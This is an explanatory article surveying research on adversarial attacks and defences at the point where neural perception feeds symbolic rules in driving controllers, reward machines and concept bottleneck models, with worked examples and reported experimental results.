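# Attacks on the perception-to-symbol interface of neurosymbolic controllers

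## What is the perception-to-symbol interface?

In a neurosymbolic controller, a neural network extracts symbols from sensor data, and a program or set of explicit rules uses them to choose the action. The symbols are short statements about the scene, such as "red light" or "door open". The perception-to-symbol interface is where the network's outputs become the facts that the program or rules use.

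The design is attractive because engineers can read its rules, compare them with traffic law and correct them. After an incident, investigators can also trace an action back to the symbols behind it. The weakness is the earlier step, in which a neural network produces the symbols. The rules operate only on these symbols, so a sound rule applied to a wrong symbol yields a wrong action. The network sometimes produces wrong symbols by accident, and an attacker can also cause it to do so.

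### One image through a controller

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example small enough to work by hand. A neural network turns a dashboard camera image into two probabilities, with sample values of 0.6 for "red light" and 0.8 for "car in front". The rule is to brake if there is a red light or a car in front.

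A rule of logic needs true or false, and 0.6 is neither. The bluntest solution is a cut-off, which counts any probability above 0.5 as true. Both statements then become facts, either one is enough for the rule, and the car brakes. Other systems keep the probabilities and calculate with them. If the two statements are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.2), or 0.92, which is again a strong case for braking. The general recipe appears in an introduction to the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Where the rules permit exactly one action for each combination of symbols, it comes down to

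p(action | image) = Σ p(symbols | image),

with the sum running over every combination of symbols that leads to that action. Their own illustration has nearly the same rule, with a pedestrian in place of the car. The network outputs 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light, and the system infers "stop".

The system that Manginas and colleagues study has one more part. A second network proposes the action from the same image, and the rules score the proposal. The score is the probability that the rules hold:

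(1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake.

Braking always satisfies the rules, while accelerating satisfies them only if neither hazard is there. With 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating, the score is 0.724. If those two numbers are swapped, so that the second network favours accelerating, the score drops to 0.356, which is a violation because it is below the threshold of 0.5. But if the first network misses both hazards and outputs zero for each, the score becomes the sum of the values for accelerating and braking, which is 1 whatever the car does. The safety check then passes, even though its rules are intact and its arithmetic is correct.

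A predicate is a statement about the scene that is true or false, such as "red light". Grounding a predicate means deciding from sensor data whether it holds now. The word "grounding" comes from the "symbol grounding problem", the difficulty of tying symbols to what they stand for. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) traces this problem to a 1990 paper by Harnad. A concept detector is a network, or part of one, that outputs whether a named attribute is present.

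Daniele and colleagues write the whole design as g(f(x)). The perception function f turns the image x into symbols, and the symbolic function g turns those symbols into a result without direct access to the image.

The harm from one wrong symbol depends on g. In one test task, g adds two handwritten digits, so misreading one digit always makes the sum wrong. The driving rule can tolerate some errors. If there is a car in front, losing "red light" still leaves a probability of 0.8 that there is a reason to stop, so the car brakes anyway. On an empty road, the red light is the only reason to stop, so the car doesn't brake if that symbol is lost.

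### The same two parts in other systems

Several research communities have arrived at this design, mostly under other names.

- **Concept bottleneck models** are classifiers that first predict named concepts and then decide from those concepts; *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes one that rates the severity of arthritis from findings such as bone spurs, with no other path from the X-ray to the verdict.
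- **SCoBots**, the game-playing agents of Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extract objects from the screen, compute relations such as distance and speed, and choose a move with a decision tree.
- **INSIGHT**, from Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, has a perception network that outputs the coordinates of objects and a set of short equations that turn coordinates into moves.
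- **Reward machines** are finite-state machines that track how far a task has progressed, and a perception component drives them from one state to the next.
- **Programmed planners** in self-driving software work on the same plan: according to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the documentation of an open-source driving system, perception passes on the state of each traffic light and planning decides whether to stop.

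Reward machines come from symbolic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward and some of the task is written in logic. Their perception component, called the labelling function, outputs which predicates hold at each step. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to fetch coffee and then go to the office. The agent's position alone doesn't determine whether it has earned the reward, because being in the office counts only after a visit to the coffee machine. The reward machine records that visit by changing state when the labelling function outputs "coffee", and it gives the reward when "office" follows.

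Autoware currently uses this design. Its rule-based planner is still the default, though users can now select a learned one.

Much of this work assumes that the interface works correctly. The main SCoBots experiments gave the agents object data from a tool that extracts it for each game, instead of using a detector to find objects on the screen. Parac and colleagues observe that most methods for learning reward machines assume a labelling function that never errs. *SoK*, a structured security survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes the standard driving pipeline as a chain in which each module relies on the correctness of the one before. Autoware's *Traffic Light* page lists heavy dependence on accurate perception as a limitation of its stop-or-go rules.

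*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) introduces the first SCoBot that detects objects itself. In the game Boxing, a rule-based agent with true object positions averaged 91.2 points, while its counterpart with a learned detector averaged 51.8. In Pong, the best such agents scored 15.0 and 14.4, respectively. Even without an attack, ordinary detection errors reduced the score by nearly half in Boxing but hardly at all in Pong, so a detector's average accuracy is a poor guide to how its mistakes will affect an agent.

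### What an attacker may know and touch

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a network err. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the altered input as close to the original, but with the model's prediction changed to one the attacker chose. A person can usually still recognise what the altered picture shows. Researchers demonstrated the weakness in spam filters in 2004 and in deep image classifiers by 2013. In outline, the attacker treats the network as a mathematical function and searches for a small change that moves its output across a threshold. In the driving example, the output for "red light" only needs to fall from 0.6 to below 0.5. Studies usually define "small" in advance, for instance by capping the change to any one pixel.

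Spoofing is a wider term that covers any way of making a sensor or detector report something that is not there or miss something that is.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the network works, but in many studies can submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its parameters. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong and justifies it as a way to test against the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical, and they can succeed despite the attacker's limited knowledge because a perturbation developed on a substitute network can carry over to the target.

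An attacker can also learn a neurosymbolic controller's rules, which are designed to be readable. Anyone who has read the rule "red light or car in front means brake" knows which predicates matter, even without knowing anything about the network.

The other assumption concerns what the attacker can touch.

| The attacker touches | In the driving example | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Something that the camera photographs, such as a sign or a roadside object | No access to the car or its software |
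| The sensor signal | The light or radio waves that reach the sensor | A position within reach of the sensor, and still no access to the software |
| The image | The pixel values, after the camera has produced them | A way into the software, or a laboratory simplification |
| The symbol | The entry "red light: false" itself | A way into the software, or a test of the rules that leaves the network out |
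| The training data | The pictures and labels from which the network learned | Influence before the car ever drives |

Some attacks need more than one of these. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and presents it again once the system is running.

A result for one row of the table does not carry over to another. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 53 papers on self-driving systems, describes two gaps an attack must cross to matter on the road. First, changing pixels in a file is far easier than changing the street so that the camera records those same pixels. Second, an error in one component need not make the vehicle fail, because a missed object may be too far away to matter, or software that tracks objects from frame to frame may fill in the missing detection. An experiment that edits symbols directly shows how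 the rules respond to a false symbol, but not whether anyone could cause that symbol from the roadside.

### Three different failures

The word "failure" covers three things here that call for different repairs.

The simplest failure is a false symbol, as when the light is red but the network outputs "false" for "red light". *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without an attacker. A mining robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It estimates a 0.6 probability of gold in one cell that holds pyrite. With a cut-off of one half, "gold" becomes true as soon as the robot digs there, the reward machine moves on to the delivery stage, and the error carries forward into every later step. An attacker can cause the same failure deliberately by falsifying a symbol.

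A controller can also fail by applying a bad rule to a correct symbol. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines planners so cautious that harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes dumped off the road, can keep a self-driving car from completing its trip. A perfect detector would not help, because the boxes really are where the detector places them.

Some symbols don't mean what their names say from the start. Labelling every concept is expensive, so engineers often train the whole system only on whether its final action is right. Marconato and colleagues point out that a network trained this way can learn a "red light" symbol that activates for either a red light or a pedestrian and still get every action right, because both lead to "stop". Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Concept bottleneck models have a related problem even when the concepts are labelled. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck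 Models* (2026) explains that the second stage can come to rely on extra information that leaks through the concept values, so the names no longer account for the decision.

When a controller logs its reasons, an attentive reader can spot a bad rule from the log alone, as in "Box beside the road, therefore stop." "Red light, therefore stop" follows a sensible rule, so the error goes unnoticed until someone checks the video and finds a pedestrian and no traffic light. A correct controller logs "No red light, no car in front, therefore drive on" on a clear road, and an attacked controller logs the same line as it drives through a red light.

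The interface raises two questions. The first is whether one false symbol can steer the controller's policy, its whole way of choosing actions, or whether other symbols and later stages compensate for the error. The second is whether readable reasoning makes this danger harder to notice, because people who can follow every step stop checking whether the symbols it starts from are true.

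## Can one false symbol change what the controller does?

The driving rule, "red light or car in front means brake", is short enough to check every case by hand.

| In front of the car | Correct action | If only "red light" is wrong | If only "car in front" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drive | Brakes | Brakes |
| A red light | Brake | Drives | Brakes |
| A car | Brake | Brakes | Drives |
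| A red light and a car | Brake | Brakes | Brakes |

A predicate is pivotal in a given situation if reversing its truth value alone changes the action. If g is the rule and s is the list of truth values, the predicate is pivotal when g(s) ≠ g(s′), where s′ differs from s only in that predicate. On a clear road both predicates are pivotal, so falsely detecting either a red light or a car in front stops the car. Hiding a red light changes the action only when no car is in front. When both hazards are present, neither predicate is pivotal, and an attacker would have to hide both to make the car drive.

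This imbalance comes from the word "or" in the rule. If engineers extend the rule to ten reasons for braking, a false report of any one of them can stop the car, so needless stops become easier to cause. But the longer list doesn't help when a red light is the only reason to brake, because the car still drives through if the light goes unreported.

If a rule joins its conditions with "and", removing one fact is enough to block the action, but adding a false one triggers it only when the other conditions hold. If a car may turn only when the light is green and the crossing is clear, losing either fact keeps it waiting. A false "crossing is clear" lets it turn whenever the light is green.

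### The arithmetic of a safety check

Probabilities make this dependence a matter of degree. In the driving system of Manginas and colleagues, the rules score each proposed action. Because accelerating and braking sum to 1, the formula for that score simplifies to

score = 1 − accelerate × hazard, where hazard = 1 − (1 − car) × (1 − red).

"Hazard" is the probability of at least one reason to brake. The score is low only when the car is likely to accelerate and the hazard is high.

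When a car is certain to accelerate and has nothing in front of it, accelerate is 1, car is 0, and the score reduces to 1 − red. If the detector correctly gives the red light a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05, below the pass mark of 0.5, and the check flags a violation. If an attacker lowers that probability to 0.05, the score rises to 0.95 and the violation passes the check. These probabilities illustrate the published formula and were not measured in an attack.

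A second hazard can compensate for a hidden red light only if the detector is fairly sure of that hazard. In the same formula, lowering "red" raises the score by the size of the drop multiplied by accelerate × (1 − car). With a car reading of 0.95, hiding the light raises the score only from 0.0025 to 0.0475, and the check still fails, as it should. With a car reading of 0.4, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.57 and the check passes.

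### A wrong label in the memory

A rule that uses only the current symbols recovers as soon as they are correct again. If a car's detector misses a red light in one image and finds it in the next, the car brakes slightly late. A controller with memory can keep acting on the error after the symbols are correct.

A reward machine is such a memory. Its core is a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and labels:

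next state = δ(current state, labels).

Nodari (2023) explains the danger with a small task in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts in a hallway between two rooms. Pressing a button in the room on the right makes a cookie appear in the room on the left, and the task ends when the agent eats the cookie. The reward machine has three states: button not pressed, cookie available, and cookie eaten. The label "button pressed" moves it from the first state to the second, and the label "cookie eaten" moves it from the second to the third.

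In the harder version of the task, the agent sees only the room it is in. Once it leaves the button, it cannot see whether there is a cookie in the other room, and the reward machine's state is its only record of this. The best policy uses that state to choose a direction, going right before the button press and left afterwards.

Suppose the labelling function outputs "button pressed" when nobody has pressed it. The machine moves to "cookie available" and the agent heads left, where it keeps looking for a cookie that does not exist. Even if every later label is correct, the machine stays in this state, because the only way out is to eat the cookie. Nodari calls the result a false belief about the state of the environment. In the opposite error, the labelling function misses a real button press, so there is a cookie but the machine still records that the button has not been pressed. This error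 is easier to repair, since the agent can press the button again.

Nodari calls inventing labels a hallucination attack and suppressing true ones a blinding attack. A missing label can also lead to a false conclusion. In one of Nodari's tasks, two keys lie in two side rooms. An agent that enters one room and finds no key there moves to the state "both keys are in the other room". If an attacker suppresses the label "key", the agent moves to that state even though the key is in plain view.

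### Random errors in three small worlds

Nodari tested these ideas in three grid worlds for a master's thesis presented as the first security analysis of reward machines. The worlds share one map, with a hallway and three rooms. The agent sees only its current room, and each move has a 10% chance of a random outcome.

- In Cookie World, the cookie appears at random in one of two rooms. Pressing the button again removes it and creates a new one.
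- In Keys World, two closed doors block the way to the goal. The agent has to find two keys and can carry only one at a time.
- In Symbol World, one room displays an instruction that names a symbol and sometimes the room to collect it from. Collecting the wrong symbol, or the right one in the wrong room, ends the attempt in failure.

Every agent had a handwritten reward machine that matched its task. Before interference, the agents Nodari used succeeded in all of their 1,000 test episodes, each limited to 500 steps. Nodari then altered the labels between the labelling function and the trained agent. The attacker in these experiments can therefore already change symbols, and the experiments include no camera or image detector.

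The noise level is the probability that the interference alters the labels at a given step. The table gives the share of episodes that failed.

| World | Invented labels, 10% noise | Invented labels, 50% noise | Suppressed labels, 10% noise | Suppressed labels, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 15.8% | 54.8% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Keys World (one agent) | 18.5% | 80.9% | 10.3% | 59.1% |
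| Symbol World | 0.7% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure for Cookie World and Symbol World comes from ten agents, but the Keys World figures come from only one. Most of the Keys World agents had learned to push against a wall in parts of the hallway and wait for a random move to free them, which made them unreliable even without interference. Nodari kept the single agent that had learned a sound policy. Another ten agents, trained with additional rewards for progress through the reward machine, all mastered the task. At 50% noise, they failed in 79% of episodes with invented labels and 64% with suppressed ones, so the sensitivity to random errors in Keys World was not limited to one agent.

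Invented labels did more damage than suppressed ones in every world. In Cookie World, much of the difference arises because the agent can retry. When the labels miss a button press, the agent loses some time pressing again, whereas an invented press sends it looking for a cookie that doesn't exist.

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) reports a success rate of 92.87% in Symbol World when half of all outputs are wrong, against 45.18% in Cookie World. The noise usually replaced one observation in the labels with another chosen at random. In Symbol World, the 7% of episodes that failed all ended with the agent collecting a wrong symbol rather than running out of time.

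The agent needs its instruction only once. When it first sees the instruction, the reward machine moves to the state for that goal. If noise changes the instruction into another valid one at that moment, the machine stores the wrong goal. Nodari and Cerutti point out that the agent would then fail even if the noise stopped. At any other time, a false instruction has almost no effect.

The failure rate in this world therefore measures how often random noise happens to occur at the right moment, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone chose the moment. At 50% noise, failed episodes took about as long as successful ones, averaging 22.6 and 22.3 steps respectively. An observer who watched only the agent's movements would see an efficient trip to a symbol, even when the agent had the wrong goal.

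Suppression could not replace one instruction with another. At the same noise level, it slowed these agents down but caused no failures.

### Hiding a chosen label

Nodari also tested targeted attacks. Repeatedly hiding one kind of label worked, but it meant changing so many labels that a defender could hardly miss it. In Cookie World, for example, the attack made 80% of episodes fail but altered 89% of the labels.

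A more selective attack hid labels only when they were about to trigger one chosen transition in the reward machine. For this, the attacker also has to know the machine's current state at each step. Nodari describes this as a grey-box attack. The next table gives the results for the versions that interfered only briefly.

| Agents | Share of labels altered | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Keys World, one agent | 0.13–0.19% | 66% |
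| Keys World, ten agents with extra progress rewards | 0.5–0.8% | 1–4% |
| Cookie World, ten agents | 0.8–2.7% | 0% |
| Symbol World, ten agents | 0.2–0.6% | 0% |

A failed Keys World episode lasts the full 500 steps, so a single label makes up 0.2% of it. If the attack hid labels only in failed episodes, the figures in the first row work out to roughly one or two hidden labels per failed episode. This comes close to showing that one false symbol can ruin the task for this agent.

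But the result comes from one agent and may not generalise. The ten agents in the second row, which had extra progress rewards, used the same reward machine and faced the same kind of attack, yet they nearly always recovered. The weakness must therefore lie at least partly in what the single agent had learned to do after a setback. Nodari also warns that the result has low statistical significance. The extra rewards are not a general defence, since the agents that had them did no better than the single agent against random suppression.

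In Cookie World, the brief attack hid only the first button press, so the agent pressed the button again and finished the task. When Nodari hid every press, all episodes failed, but that attack altered 73% of the labels. In Symbol World, even when one transition was always suppressed, only about 12% of episodes failed. There are nine possible instructions, each with its own transition, so blocking one transition affects about one episode in nine.

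These differences extend the idea of a pivotal predicate from a single decision to a whole task. The transition for one instruction is pivotal only in episodes that use that instruction. The first observation of the instruction is pivotal in every episode, and an error there persists because the machine stores it. A hidden button press is also pivotal, but its effect ends with the next press. The same wrong symbol can be harmless, damaging or decisive, depending on whether the current step depends on it, whether the controller stores it, and whether the task gives the controller another chance. A driving rule without memory gets another chance with every new image, but this helps little once the car has entered the junction.

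### Policies that treat labels as uncertain

The agents in these experiments accepted every label as fact, which they arguably should not have done. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to decide whether a light is red through a camera lens covered in slush, in glare from the sun, or from behind a truck. The paper treats the state of the reward machine as something the agent cannot observe and has to estimate. A good policy then takes the uncertainty into account. The mining robot that cannot tell gold from pyrite, for instance, would dig in several places before going to the depot.

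The usual way to express such doubt is a belief, a list of probabilities with one entry for each state of the reward machine. After every step, the agent updates it:

new belief in state u = Σ (old belief in state v) × P(labels),

with the sum running over every earlier state v and every set of labels that would move the machine from v to u. The policy receives the whole list instead of a single state.

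Parac and colleagues work through an example with their coffee-and-office task. The map has 108 squares, and two of them hold a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there is not. Suppose it reports a machine. Because machines are so rare, false alarms from the other 106 squares are a serious alternative, and Bayes' rule gives

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

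The agent therefore assigns a probability of about 0.65 to having the coffee and 0.35 to still needing it. A threshold of 0.5 would discard the 0.35 and record the coffee as collected.

Discarding uncertainty can also train an agent to behave unsafely. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car must pass a traffic light, collect a package and return, but it can only see ahead. If it reverses through the junction, it can't see the light's colour. If the light is green more often than red, a cut-off then always records "no red light", so training rewards the car for reversing through the junction. This happens without an attacker, even though each individual estimate is the most likely one.

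Keeping a belief can also mislead the controller, because the standard update treats each reading as fresh evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has not yet entered the kitchen. The probability that someone has already washed the dishes is 1/3, and it stays at 1/3 while the robot waits outside. But the update gives 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps, which is 0.87 after five steps and 0.98 after ten, so the robot becomes almost certain that the dishes are washed without ever checking. Li and colleagues avoid this by training a network to predict the state of the reward machine directly, without estimating each symbol separately. Parac and colleagues note that this requires correct labels during training.

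### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM goes further than these policies by learning the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. It then uses a belief over the learned machine's states. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version. For each recorded episode, the method samples several possible versions of what happened, according to the label probabilities. A logic-learning program looks for a simple machine that explains most of them. The program can leave some examples unexplained in exchange for a penalty, so one sensor error does not force a false transition into the machine. If the beliefs at the end of episodes repeatedly disagree with the actual outcomes, the method learns a new machine.

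The 2024 tests used an office grid with three tasks: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail, and visiting four locations in order. When only the sensors for the first step were noisy, agents often performed as well as agents that had a correct handwritten machine. The exceptions were the noisiest setting of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest settings of the four-location task. When every sensor for the coffee task was noisy, Parać and colleagues found a practical limit at a label reliability of about 0.75. At 0.5, training did not finish within 24 hours.

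In the journal version of October 2026, Parac and colleagues replaced the original tables of values with neural networks and added a continuous world, in which the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives:

- **A correct handwritten machine.** Prob-IRM came close to it on most tasks, though it usually needed longer because it had to learn the machine first. At 80% sensor accuracy, its results on the four-location task fell because of one particularly difficult set of maps.
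- **A learner that assumes correct labels.** This method solved the office tasks without noise and deteriorated clearly with it. On the four-location task, it failed to converge under noise.
- **A network with general memory and no reward machine.** It did not reliably solve any of the office tasks. It eventually solved two of the three ball tasks, more slowly than Prob-IRM.

A machine that is correct for perfect labels is not necessarily the best one for unreliable labels. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten machine can jump from start to finish if the labels "coffee" and "office" appear together. With two noisy sensors, each step adds a little probability to this false success, and over a long episode the accumulated probability can end the task too early. The learned machine built up that probability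 more slowly.

Task length was a bigger problem. At 80% sensor accuracy, agents did well when they had to visit up to three locations, slightly worse with four and much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without any label error shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer, which leaves too few clean examples to learn from.

The Prob-IRM experiments also included a test that replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, the closest these experiments come to a real concept detector. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the label. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handwritten machine, but both settled below the best achievable performance. Keeping a belief helped less with the trained classifiers' errors than with the simulated sensors' errors, which followed a simple formula.

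### Why random noise is not an adversary

This is good evidence that an agent can tolerate accidental errors, but much weaker evidence that it can tolerate deliberate ones, because an attacker can violate the assumptions that make the agent's belief reliable.

Prob-IRM requires accurate error rates for its sensors. In the coffee example, 0.65 is correct only if the sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of squares without a coffee machine. If someone causes the alarm, the calculation still gives 0.65, because it has no term for deliberate errors. The method also treats different sensors' errors as independent, but an attacker could falsify two symbols together. Finally, it assumes that the environment's signal of whether an episode has ended in success or failure is correct, and it needs this signal to expose a bad reward machine.

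Repeated readings can also inflate an agent's confidence. In Parac and colleagues' coffee example, the agent stays on the same square and receives the same reading again. Its belief that it has the coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, though it has learned nothing new. They report that this did little practical harm in their experiments, where the errors were accidental. An attacker who held a false reading steady would raise the agent's confidence in the same way.

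The cut-off does not work any better. In a test with 80% reliable labels, both versions of Prob-IRM succeeded with a cut-off of 0.7 and failed completely with one of 0.9, which rejected every label. A designer who knows the noise level in advance can choose a suitable value, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that level.

Neither version of Prob-IRM was tested against an attacker who chose which label to falsify and when. Nodari, who co-wrote both versions, had tested such attacks only on agents that took every label as fact. It is still unknown whether an agent with a belief would recover from the brief suppression that defeated the single Keys World agent.

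## How have concept detectors been attacked?

Nodari edited labels directly, which does not show how hard it is to make a trained network produce a false label. Most of the evidence on that question comes from concept bottleneck models. These models classify single inputs and do not control anything, but their first stage predicts concepts, as a controller's concept detector does.

Some attacks on concept detectors change the detected concepts but not the final answer, so that the model gives a correct answer for false reasons. Others change the concepts in order to change the answer. Under the driving rule, hiding a red light changes the action unless there is also a car in front, in which case it falsifies only the logged reason.

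### A right answer with false reasons

Attacks on explanations are older than attacks on bottleneck models. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) targeted TCAV, a tool that estimates how strongly a classifier depends on a concept, such as stripes, which the user defines with a set of example pictures. The attack left the classifier unchanged but slightly altered the example pictures, so that layers that had been sensitive to stripes no longer appeared to be. A targeted version raised the scores of three chosen concepts. Even random noise in the pictures, with no attacker involved, shifted the scores.

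Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, made the founding study of such attacks on bottleneck models. Their attacker knows the whole network and alters the picture to be classified. If f is the concept detector and g the stage that turns concepts into a class, the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that will

maximise D(f(x), f(x + δ)), subject to g(f(x + δ)) = g(f(x)) and |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel.

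D measures how far the concepts have moved in the direction the attacker wants. The first condition keeps the final class the same, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation tries to change it. The second caps the change to any one pixel at ε so that a person won't notice it.

The choice of D gives three attacks. Erasure removes a concept the detector had reported, introduction adds concepts it had not reported, and confounding does both. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, an attack on a knee X-ray raises the reading for bone spurs to a very high value without changing the overall severity grade. A doctor who trusts the reading might order expensive drugs or surgery for a problem the patient does not have.

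They tested three collections of pictures:

- **ConceptMNIST** contains handwritten digits with 12 concepts. Ten of these name the digit ("is a 4"), and the other two record whether its printed form has straight or curved lines.
- **CUB** contains photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak size.
- **The knee X-rays** come from a long-running study of arthritis and have ten medical concepts, each measured on a scale.

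They drew 500 test pictures at random from each collection and skipped those that the model already misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. The table gives the share of concepts that the erasure attack removed. For the X-rays, a concept counts as removed when its value moves by more than a fixed amount.

| How the model was trained | ConceptMNIST | CUB birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
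| Jointly | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequentially | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid of the two | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Jointly, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

A control perturbation that did not target the concept scores removed at most 4% of concepts from the jointly trained models. The high rates therefore come from targeting the concepts, and an ordinary robustness test that checks only the final class could miss the problem.

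On the digits, the introduction attack on jointly trained models added, on average, 114% as many new concepts as the picture originally had. A digit has two or three true concepts and lacks at most one of the two line concepts, so many of the additions must have been the names of other digits. The model could then classify a picture as a 4 while detecting both "is a 4" and "is a 7". The contradiction does not prevent this classification because the second stage uses graded scores, so a strong "4" can outweigh a weaker "7". On the birds, the same attack added about a third as many concepts as were there before, and the model kept 92% of the original ones.

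### Does the training method matter?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that jointly trained models are easier to attack than sequentially trained ones. Sequential training fits the concept detector first, on concept labels alone, and then leaves it unchanged while the final stage learns. Joint training fits the detector and the final stage together, using both concept labels and class labels. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training lets a concept pick up accidental links to the class labels, which an attacker can exploit.

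The erasure results support this, most clearly on the digits. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The introduction attack on birds had rates of 33% for joint training and 30% for sequential training, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. The confounding attack on the X-rays affected sequentially trained models more, shifting their concept values by 1.06 on average, compared with 0.57 in jointly trained models. Sequential training reduces some of the exposure but is not a defence by itself, since more than half of the bird concepts still disappeared under the erasure attack.

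Adversarial training helped much more. It alters each training picture to disturb the detector's concepts as much as possible, then teaches the detector to give the correct concepts anyway. Sinha and colleagues combined this with the hybrid schedule, which trains the detector alone for the first half of training and the whole model for the second. When they doubled the permitted pixel change, erasure on the birds rose from 65% to 99% in the undefended joint model, but only from 23% to 31% in the defended model.

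Even with the defence, confounding replaced much of the concept list for the birds. The overlap between the lists before and after the attack, measured as shared concepts divided by all concepts on either list, rose from 0.20 without the defence to 0.54 with it, so nearly half of the combined list still differed. The defended hybrid was also less accurate on the birds than the joint model, with a classification error of 28% rather than 19% and a concept error of 18% rather than 13%. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of defended and undefended models as similar, which is true of the digits but hardly of the birds.

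Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kinds of perturbation used in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* and use logical rules instead. Their system, AGAIN, stores rules about which concepts go together, which exclude each other, and which belong to which class. If a model answers "dog" and gives "wings" as a reason, the combination breaks a rule. AGAIN scores how well the reported concepts fit the rules, given the class, and switches concepts between present and absent when the score is too low. It needs no examples of the attack. In tests on birds, digits and hospital records, it produced more coherent explanations under unfamiliar perturbations than several other bottleneck models.

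AGAIN would detect a digit labeled as both a 4 and a 7. It would not detect a false concept that fits the rules, and a human reader is likely to miss that kind of error too. The method also assumes that the attack leaves the final class correct. If the class is wrong, AGAIN may change the concepts to match it, which would make the error look better supported.

Few designers of bottleneck models have addressed such attacks. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compares ten designs and lists only two as robust to perturbations.

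### Changing the answer through the concepts

Attacks on concept detectors are more serious for a controller when they change its action. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) alter images to mislead the part of a model that recognises attributes, then trace how the error affects the final class. Their example is a no-entry sign, which the model identifies by three attributes: red, circle and slash. The model assigns a probability to every combination of attributes, then scores each sign by adding up the support from each combination, weighted by its probability. An attack that shifts the colour towards blue moves probability to "blue, circle, slash", which gives little support to "no entry", so the model can choose a different sign.

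Chen and Zhao prove that the final probabilities cannot change by more than the attribute probabilities do. The reasoning stage in their model therefore never amplifies an attack, though the proof does not show that it corrects one. To get some correction, they let the model credit a combination of attributes to a sign that it nearly matches. If every two signs differ in at least three attributes, a combination with one wrong attribute is still closest to the right sign. In their image tests, this version withstood three types of attack better than other bottleneck models.

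This correction depends on redundant attributes, which safety rules often lack. For example, if the detector wrongly reports no red light on an otherwise empty road, no other symbol can correct the error.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that bottleneck models were easier to fool than ordinary classifiers when the attacker changed the concepts an image generator used to make the picture, but harder to fool when the attacker changed the generator's random starting values.

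### How far must the concepts move?

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, starts from the concept values and calculates how far they must move before the answer changes. The paper presents itself as the first systematic study of concept-level attacks, four years after Sinha and colleagues, whom it does not cite. Its model tells 15 bird species apart using 312 concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The final layer is linear, which means that it multiplies each concept value by a weight, adds up a score for every species and picks the highest. For a bird of species y and a rival species t, the distance to the point where the answer flips is

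distance = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖,

where w_y and w_t are the two species' lists of weights, and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The smallest distance over all rivals is the smallest change that works.

For the undefended model, Sridhar reports a typical smallest change of 0.46, less than it takes to move one concept halfway from "absent" to "present". Spread evenly over all 312 concepts, it is about 0.026 each, too little to move most values across a cut-off of 0.5, so the species could change while the list of reported concepts stayed the same. The final layer is fragile in this way because it takes graded values as input. Most changes of this size would not affect a rule that first turns each value into true or false, so the figure does not apply to a rule such as "red light means brake".

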